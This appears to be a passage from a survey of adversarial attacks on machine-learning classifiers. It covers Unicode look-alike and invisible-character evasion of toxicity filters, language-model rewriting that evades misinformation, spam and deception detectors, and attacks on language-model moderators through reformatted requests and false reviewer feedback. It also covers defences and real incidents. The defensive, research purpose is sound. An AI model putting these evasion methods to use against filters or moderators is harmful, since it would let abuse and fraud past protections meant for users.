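Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless phrases. When the researchers added "not" to the phrases, so that they no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The model evidently reacted much more to particular words than to what the sentence meant, which would explain why misspelling those words fooled it and why negating them still left the scores high.

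These scores come from a version of Perspective that no longer exists. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective received 500 million requests a day at its peak and that Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update. The paper cites a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer texts in a standard collection as toxic than an earlier version had. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested Perspective after a major update with a new set of adversarial sentences and still found serious weaknesses.

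Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some changes to a text, unlike misspellings, don't show on the screen. The Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. The Latin letter "a" is 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one, a person reads the usual word, but the classifier receives a different sequence of numbers and may split the word into unfamiliar pieces or treat it as unknown.

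Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of change:

- **Invisible characters**, which take up no space on the screen.
- **Look-alikes**, such as the Cyrillic letter above.
- **Reordering characters**, which exist for languages written from right to left. They can make stored text appear in a different order.
- **Deletion characters**, such as a backspace, which remove a letter from the display while the classifier still receives it.

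The criticism of synonym attacks mostly doesn't apply to these attacks, because the displayed text keeps its meaning and grammar. The budget ranges from one to five changes. The researchers chose the changes with a genetic search like the one Cerreta and Costa used for their masks, but with at most 10 rounds.

The researchers attacked three commercial systems (Perspective, Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translation service) and open models from IBM, Facebook and Hugging Face. All were vulnerable to at least some of the changes. Look-alikes, reordering and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on toxicity detection, probably because the software discarded them before they reached the model. Cost limited the commercial tests to 50 sentences for Perspective and 20 for each translation service.

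Hiding the model's scores from the attacker gave almost no protection. Against a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, targeted attacks with five changes succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the attacker could see the scores and 79.6% when it could see only the labels.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) studies attacks that use invisible characters against commercial text services. It cites phishing emails from 2018 that got past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by including these characters in their web addresses.

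### What Unicode normalization misses

Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Normalization converts such variants to one standard form. NFKC, a broader version, also replaces characters that differ only in style, so the wide letters used in East Asian text become ordinary ones.

NFKC normalization is designed to unify different encodings of the same character, so applying it before classification does not undo every character-level attack. For example, it does not convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because they are different letters that look alike.

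| Change | Effect of NFKC | What else the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wide or stylised letters | Converts them to ordinary letters | Nothing more needed |
| Look-alikes from another alphabet | None | Replace them using a list of confusable characters |
| Invisible characters | Usually none | Remove them |
| Reordering characters | None | Put the text into the order that readers see |
| Deletion characters | None | Carry out the deletion or reject the text |

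Removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters can damage legitimate messages. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep some letters apart, and many emoji use another to join their parts. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would garble Russian. An operator can reduce the harm by replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets, but a short word made entirely of look-alikes would then get through.

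Boucher and colleagues also tried rendering the text as an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives only what a person would see. In a translation test, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

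None of this corrects a misspelling in ordinary letters. Hosseini and colleagues suggested a spell checker, but warned that it could increase false alarms.

### Rewriting by language models

Large language models can now produce the fluent paraphrases that Morris and colleagues were waiting for. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such paraphrases to attack misinformation detectors that search a database for evidence about a short claim and then judge whether the evidence supports it. Swapping single words rarely defeats these detectors because the search still finds the right evidence. Rewriting the whole claim can make the search return irrelevant evidence or make the detector misjudge the evidence it finds.

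One language model rewrites the claim. Checks then test whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, reads well and fools the detector, which returns only "true" or "false". If any check fails, a second language model uses the failed attempts to revise the first model's instructions. The method needs about 10 queries, compared with hundreds for TextFooler on longer texts.

The attack succeeded 46.92% of the time on average against two academic and two commercial detectors, compared with at most 26.56% for earlier black-box methods. Human reviewers confirmed that the rewrites were coherent and kept the meaning, so the result is more convincing than the early synonym attacks, even though those attacks succeeded more often. The rewrites were harder to read than the originals, and simplifying the text before checking it made the attack up to 65.18% less effective. An attacker with access to the complete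 system could look for rewrites that still evade detection after simplification.

Email filters are also vulnerable. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier finding that rephrasing emails with a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail's spam filter, Apache SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. The attacker may not need to search for adversarial wording, because ordinary rephrasing removes the wording that the filters learned to recognise.

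Research on detecting lies in written statements has compared ordinary with deliberate rewriting. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had a language model rewrite invented personal stories to sound true. The rewrites fooled both people and machine-learning models when they were tailored to the type of judge. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), deliberate rewriting made a false statement pass as truthful on the first attempt 53.8% of the time. Plain paraphrasing, with no attempt to deceive the detector, succeeded 35.4% of the time, about two thirds as often.

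Making true statements look false almost never worked, with success rates of 0.0% for deliberate rewriting and 0.8% for paraphrasing, possibly because the detector classifies polished, machine-written text as truthful.

### Language models as classifiers

Operators increasingly use language models as classifiers too. The same email study cites several tests in which models such as GPT-4o matched or beat smaller models trained specifically to detect spam and phishing. Language models are also trained on a lot of misspelled text, so they should be harder to fool with simple edits.

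*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested how well language models detect text-message spam after spaces are added, characters are inserted, deleted or swapped, and words are substituted. Without special training, Llama 2 labelled 96.4% to 98.2% of the altered messages correctly, compared with 94.9% of the originals. After training on spam, Mixtral scored between 97.4% and 100%. DeepSeek's model handled the alterations less well.

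However, the edits raised the filter's accuracy, so the attack was weak. They apparently made spam look more like spam, and a real attacker would keep only the edits that worked. The results show good resistance to common tricks but provide little evidence about attackers who query the filter and adapt.

Changing the form of a message can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than misspelling it. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) presents false headlines to a language-model fact-checker inside requests to translate them, summarise them or answer a multiple-choice question. The fact-checker becomes less reliable even though the claims are unchanged. A traditional classifier cannot fail in the same way because it cannot follow requests. Similar attacks can also affect the filters that guard chatbots.

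A conversational language model can also change its answer later. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests moderation models by giving them false feedback, written to look like a human reviewer's, after they have judged a post correctly. The feedback could make them approve hateful posts or condemn harmless ones. The attacker must be able to write to the model after its first judgment, which an ordinary user usually can't do unless the platform passes appeals or reports to the same model.

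Many of the smaller toxicity classifiers still in use were trained on posts written by people. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) warns that they often misclassify abuse written by a language model. It also tested attacks on two standard classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and on Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta. Vulnerability varied considerably with the group a comment was about, across 20 groups in one dataset and 13 in another. An average success rate can therefore hide that a filter protects some groups much less than others.

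## Defences, and which attackers they stop

A defence can stop one attacker completely and have no effect on another. For example, detecting long series of test queries does not stop someone who designs an adversarial sticker without querying the service. Operators therefore need to know who is likely to attack before they choose a defence.

### Adversarial training

Against attackers who have the model itself, the most widely studied defence is adversarial training. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a min-max problem:

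min_θ E_{(x, y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the engineer chooses parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the engineer runs a PGD attack on each batch of training images, then takes one training step on the altered images with their correct labels. The attack has to start afresh for each batch because the previous training step changed the model. With ten PGD steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

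Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier can rely on one of two features, and the attacker can change either by up to 0.03:

| Feature | Values | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1 | 90% | 90% |
| B | +0.02 or −0.02 | 99% | 0% |

Ordinary training favours B because it is right more often. Adversarial training favours A because the attacker can't reverse it, but the resulting model makes ten times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs.

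The public ranking RobustBench shows how well the method works on real images. The figures below come from its rankings for CIFAR-10 (as of April 2026) and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
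| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top-ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These are large improvements on 0%, but an attacker can still find pictures that work. The top CIFAR-10 model gets about 26% of pictures wrong under attack, including 6% that it gets wrong without an attack. If the results are independent, an attacker with five suitable pictures has about a 78% chance that at least one works.

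Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design and found that the robust models lost an average of 4 to 14 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, depending on the images and the budget, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For a service that labels a million pictures a day, a loss of 8.5 points means 85,000 more mistakes a day, even if nobody attacks. The top CIFAR-10 model seems to lose only 1.1 points, but this comparison is less fair because the model is a larger network than the undefended one and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data.

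The ranking also depends on the chosen ε. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied ε, all ten of its ImageNet models moved by at least two places. The paper also points out that the available benchmarks do not cover attacks that change only a few pixels by a large amount.

### Randomized smoothing

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means only that the known attacks failed on that share of the pictures. Certified defences come with a proof, for a particular input, that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the label.

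The best-known method for large images is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, all the noisy copies shift by δ too. When δ is small compared with σ, the shifted copies are mostly ones that the original picture could also have produced, so the probability cannot fall below

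Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The label is safe while this value stays above one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.25 could lower the label's share to 84% at worst, and one of size 0.5 to 50%. More noise would extend the radius for a given p, but it would also make the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p.

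Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label for 49% of ImageNet pictures within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, alters each colour value by only a third of a brightness level. The ImageNet test in the table above allows changes about 12 times as large. The method is also slow, since the researchers ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to calculate its radius.

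Other methods can prove robustness without adding noise. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.40 percentage points. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

### Changes outside the budget

Certificates and robust accuracy figures do not cover changes that are larger than the budget or of a different kind. For example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture. If the patch changes each colour value it covers by 0.3, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 26, more than 50 times the radius of 0.5. Rotating the picture or photographing the object from another angle can also change the pixel values by much more than the budget allows.

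Text has no direct equivalent of a small ε. Researchers have proved robustness guarantees against word swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, but a paraphrase can change every word and the sentence structure. Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language as an open research gap. Operators can undo some character-level changes with Unicode normalization and related filters, but these filters don't stop paraphrases.

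### Gradient masking

Gradient masking defences make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

If a transfer or query attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack in a test, that is a sign of gradient masking. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so this result means the white-box attack was too weak and the reported robustness is too high.

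RobustBench lists several models whose accuracy fell further when someone tried an attack suited to the defence:

| Defence | Robust accuracy with AutoAttack | Best known figure | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra stabilising layer (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | Attack transferred from the model it was based on |
| Neurons that switch off unless they are among the strongest (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | A gradient attack and 30 runs of the Square Attack |
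| Filter on the network's internal features (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | Gradient attack with a smooth approximation of the filter |

The stabilising layer is the clearest case. It seemed to add almost five points to the original model's robust accuracy of 66.56%, but the transferred attack showed that the new model was probably slightly less robust than the original.

Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Auto-ART* cites research that found it in some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. RobustBench accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, partly because developers might otherwise design models that resist only AutoAttack.

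### Giving query attackers less to work with

An operator who keeps the model on a server can limit what attackers learn from their queries, most simply by returning fewer scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) states that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. This is true of those attacks, but the attacker can switch to one that needs only labels. The best of these needed about 20 queries per picture on commercial services in 2026. Honest customers would also lose the scores, which they may need to set their own confidence cut-off.

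Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 1,752 queries takes 18 days with one account, or one day with 18 accounts. An attack that needs 20 queries would not reach the limit.

Adding randomness makes each answer less informative. Panebianco and colleagues mention one such method, Small Noise Defense, which adds slight noise to every incoming picture. Suppose two test pictures would normally score 0.617 and 0.623, and the noise makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference of 0.006 is then smaller than the noise. The attacker can reduce the error in the difference to 0.003 by repeating both queries about 22 times and averaging, which takes 44 queries instead of two. Randomness therefore makes an attack require more queries but doesn't prevent it, and too much randomness makes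 the answers worse for everyone.

### Detecting similar queries

Most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for such a series. The original system tracked each account separately, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts.

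Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with recent queries from all accounts. Comparing the pictures directly would take too long, since checking one picture against a million others took 23 minutes on their server. Blacklight instead gives each picture a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values to coarse levels, which removes very small changes.
2. It puts the values in one long row and divides the row into overlapping windows, each 20 values long for small pictures.
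3. It converts each window into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The operator mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't calculate the same numbers.
4. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if the fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,053 windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 of them, so on average less than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint changes.

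Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests, usually after two to six queries. Because the Boundary Attack starts from a different picture, it took longer to detect, but fewer than 40 queries on average. When Blacklight rejected each flagged query, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. Against the earlier system by Chen and colleagues, 78% to 100% of such persistent attacks succeeded.

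The same idea can help against model theft. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that the method Papernot and colleagues used to train a surrogate also creates new queries by slightly changing old ones.

Later evaluations, which used adaptive attackers who know that a detector is present and adjust their queries to it, were less favourable. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) concludes that comparing queries one pair at a time is vulnerable to such attackers and can also flag harmless queries. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight. Li and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, had found that it resisted several countermeasures well, so a developer's own adaptive tests are not enough.

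Lee and colleagues try to make detection more reliable by also checking how the scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Their system detected up to 100% of the query sequences that contained an attack and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the others, compared with 42% for earlier systems. They expect it not to flag harmless security camera footage, even though the frames look alike, because they assume that the scores of successive frames are independent. This is doubtful when the same parked car stays in view for an hour.

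### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate detector can produce more alarms than anyone can check. Li and colleagues mention services that receive tens of millions of queries a day. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries, a service with ten million queries a day gets 10,000 false alarms.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of attack queries, and ten attackers are active each day:

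| Queries per attacker | Attack queries flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 20 | 180 | 10,000 | 1.8% |

As attacks become more efficient, a detector's alarms become less useful, even if it works as well as before. How the operator responds to them then matters a great deal. Li and colleagues prefer to reject the flagged query instead of banning the account, partly because a mistake then denies an honest customer only one answer. An operator who banned every flagged account would lose thousands of honest customers a day.

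None of these measures affects an attacker who never queries the target. This is now a serious problem for at least some systems. In a 2026 test described earlier, the share of unsafe images that two commercial models detected fell below 10% when the pictures were prepared entirely on public models. Li and colleagues had considered the problem minor in 2020 because attacks with surrogate models had low success rates and adversarial training seemed to work against them.

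### Defences against physical attacks

Wei and colleagues classified 47 papers on defences against physical attacks. In 30 of them the defence changes the model or its training, in 16 it processes the image before the model receives it, and in only one it checks the model's output.

Many processing methods look for a patch and cover it. PatchCleanser, introduced by Xiang and colleagues in 2021, covers different parts of the picture in turn. At least one cover hides the whole patch, so the classifier's answer for that version does not depend on the patch. If the answers disagree, the system adds a second cover to decide which answer to trust. It can guarantee the result if the classifier gives the correct label for every possible pair of covers.

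On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% against any square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. This is much more practical than a guarantee against changes of a third of a brightness level, but 2% of a 224 by 224 picture is only about 32 by 32 pixels. A poster over a whole stop sign or a wrap over a whole car would be far too large for the guarantee to apply.

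Another defence is to combine several kinds of sensor. A printed pattern can mislead a camera, but it does not change the shape that a lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, measures. In 2021 Cao and colleagues tested whether one object could fool both. With full knowledge of the models, they optimized the shapes of objects such as traffic cones, and the objects escaped detection by open-source driving systems more than 90% of the time. The second sensor made the attack harder, since the attacker had to make a specially shaped object instead of a sticker. But it did not provide independent protection, because the same shape misled both sensors.

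A system can also compare results over time, as a car does when it keeps a sign in memory after one brief detection. How much this helps depends on how many detections the system requires. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and each attack works half the time:

| The car accepts a sign after | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 detection in 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
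| 6 detections in 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 detections in 10 | 95% | 5% |

A stricter detection rule protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. The same trade-off applies when a car combines several sensors. Requiring them all to agree makes it harder to fake an object but easier to hide one, while reacting to any single sensor does the reverse. Missing a real stop sign is probably more dangerous than detecting a false one, but in emergency braking a false obstacle can also cause a crash.

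Checking whether a label fits an object's movement avoids some of this trade-off. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented in 2023, raises an alarm if, for example, something labelled as a person moves like a car. It caught 99% of adaptive attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 96% of attacks in real-world experiments with displayed or projected patches. But at that false-alarm rate, a car that passes 200 objects on a trip would get about ten false alarms. PercepGuard also can't detect attacks that hide an object completely, because there is no label to check.

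### Secrecy

Keeping the model secret forces attackers to query it or rely on a surrogate, and both are usually harder than following the gradient. This protection ends if someone copies the model from a phone or a stolen camera. The undefended CIFAR-10 model in the first results table has no other protection, so a leak would reduce its robust accuracy to 0%. The top-ranked model's robust accuracy of about 74% at the same budget does not depend on secrecy, because its developers have published the model and the tests already assume a white-box attacker.

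If the operator replaces a leaked model with one trained on similar data, an attacker can use the old model as a very good surrogate for the new one. Blacklight's secret value is easier to replace, and the operator can change it every day when the system clears its stored fingerprints.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether a defence works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that companies have protected users by combining several safeguards and keeping the details secret. They warn that this prevents outside researchers from testing the systems rigorously, and may make the systems appear safe while leaving their real weaknesses poorly understood.

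### Is robustness improving?

Rando and colleagues argue that a decade of research has brought little progress. They say that even the "toy" problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They think the move to language models has made things worse. Researchers can count an image classifier's mistakes, but there is no exact definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and researchers often cannot tell which version of a commercial model they are testing.

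RobustBench gives the best evidence that defences have improved. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% for the model by Mądry and colleagues to almost 74% in 2024, with the same perturbation budget and standard set of attacks. ImageNet models have improved too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

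This is real progress on a narrow problem, but the top CIFAR-10 model used 6,000 synthetic images for every picture in the original training set, and its robust accuracy is still 20 points below its ordinary accuracy. Progress may have slowed, since Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. However, researchers may have turned to language models, so the absence of newer models does not prove that the method has reached its limit.

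Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may resist typical attacks better than older ones, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, because most models still fail against a determined attacker. They also consider the view that the field looks less successful because it now addresses realistic attackers instead of artificial limits.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as progress than about the results. Better average resistance is valuable to an operator whose attackers mostly reuse known tricks. It helps much less if one successful attack can cause serious harm, or if attackers can share an example that works. By that stricter standard, Rando and colleagues are largely right about image classifiers too, since even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies a quarter of images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

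### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article names explicitly. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

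The article doesn't set a perturbation budget ε, a minimum robust accuracy or a particular test. A provider that reports high accuracy on ordinary inputs could therefore still have to show separately that its protection against attackers is appropriate to the risk. Technical standards will probably determine much of what counts as appropriate in practice.

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

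Even then, Article 15 will not cover many of the classifiers in this field. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not ordinary spam filters or general image-labelling services. The article will not apply directly to a car's sign reader either, because cars come under separate EU vehicle rules. However, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

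## What attackers do in practice

Public records contain very few cases of criminals using optimized adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, model theft or poisoned training data.

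A keyword search can miss attacks, because a report may describe them in other words and many victims report nothing. Researchers disagree about whether the low numbers mean the threat is small.

### The argument that attackers have easier options

In their 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic attacker who needed an indistinguishable change, and compared such changes with easier alternatives. Someone who has to pass both a face recognition system and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, which fool only the software. Self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs anyway, because wind can blow a sign over.

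Gilmer and colleagues tried a crude attack on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which was the best defended at the time. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, leaving the digit readable. The attack used no gradients and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that a classifier is rarely the only obstacle. They describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth classifies the content. A long series of test queries is likely to trigger the first layer, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

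Research papers seldom include these obstacles. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

Query counts can also be a poor guide to the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The dates exaggerate the difference in effort because the winners waited to see how others did, but the winners also needed considerable knowledge of how web pages work.

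### One hundred phishing pages

The best-known evidence that real attackers use simple methods comes from a commercial phishing detector. It uses several image classifiers to check a web page's logo, layout and input forms, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues examined its July 2022 logs for only the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most.

The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages they reviewed were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

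The most common methods among the 100 pages were:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Some phishers combined methods, and a few misspelled words such as "password". None of these techniques requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

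The detector was uncertain enough about all 100 pages to send them for human review, but the study doesn't show how many evaded it. The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks, because the detector would automatically allow an optimized page that it confidently classified as harmless, and no analyst would see it. The researchers say they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, because it is extremely difficult to tell an optimized page from a lucky guess.

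In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues partly fill this gap by studying phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were caught only when recipients reported them. To analyse the messages, they had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a site shows security scanners a harmless page and victims the real one. Cloaking makes a perturbation unnecessary because the classifier never receives the malicious page. However, the sample contains only messages that somebody noticed.

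Later papers often repeat the 2022 conclusion without adding evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

### The replies

Attackers can optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a gradient to choose which parts of a file to change, but notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best. So the title of the 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" could be true even if attackers ran query attacks every day.

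Another is that the tools now take less effort to build and use. The best attack on commercial image services needs only about 20 queries, and AI assistants wrote all the software for the adversarial licence-plate rim. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimization took less work than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common signature for defenders to block. This was a good objection at the time, but AI assistants can now do much of that engineering too.

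In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) expect adversarial examples to eventually become the easiest way into companies' systems if those companies improve only their ordinary security. They consider governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models most at risk.

The third reply is that the research has other purposes. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, added a note to it defending work on small perturbations as basic research that may help security later. Raff and colleagues say the work would matter even without real attacks, because it helps explain what models learn. These are good reasons to study small perturbations, but they don't justify a company paying for a defence against them.

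For that decision, the number of attacks matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

p · A = z.

A model with 85% accuracy would lose 8.5 percentage points if it were made robust, based on the average loss on ImageNet in the tests described earlier. The robust version would then be worthwhile only if more than 10% of inputs were attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Both true thresholds are higher, because robust training adds costs and the robust model handles attacks less well than ordinary inputs.

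A spam filter could easily exceed either threshold, although most spammers don't use small perturbations. A service that labels holiday photos probably wouldn't reach even the lower one.

### Documented cases

The research organisation MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* labels techniques "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". "Realized" means that someone has used the technique in a real incident, but the technique may be only a preparatory step, such as downloading a public model, so the label doesn't prove that anyone has carried out a whole attack.

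| Case | Who did it? | Adversarial example in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Researchers | Yes |
| Proofpoint email filter | Researchers | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure service | Testers in an authorised exercise | Yes |
| Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals | No |

In 2019 two researchers from Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's antivirus product and found that its model was strongly biased towards files containing text associated with a particular game. Adding such text got all of that May's ten most common malware programs past the detector, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The files still worked as malware, so they were adversarial examples, but the attack resembled the "good word" attacks on spam filters more than a gradient search.

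CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the method without rewriting their malware. Cylance began distributing a fix on 21 July 2019. The case is good evidence that criminals could easily have used an adversarial example, but it doesn't show that any did.

The Proofpoint case was closer to a standard transfer attack. The filter added information about its decisions to emails, and researchers used that information to train a copy of the model. They then found messages that fooled the copy and sent them to the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers had not attacked other parts of the detection system. Proofpoint would still have been safer if it had kept information about the filter's decisions out of the emails.

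In the Azure case, the testers used the target's model and data to optimize their inputs, then submitted them to the production system and achieved their goal, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE entry, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*. White-box attacks can evidently work on a live service, but these attackers already had the model.

Criminals in China turned stolen photographs of other people into deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. They used these to pass a tax office's face check and issue invoices under the stolen identities, and obtained $77 million. The forged faces were meant to look like the real people's, and a human examiner might have accepted them too, so this was impersonation rather than an adversarial example.

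Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and this was the only one in which criminals are known to have stolen money. They left out cases that relied only on human effort or lacked other published sources, so eight is not the total number of incidents. Even so, the largest documented loss came from a forgery that involved no perturbation.

### Camera evasion: one effect, several motives

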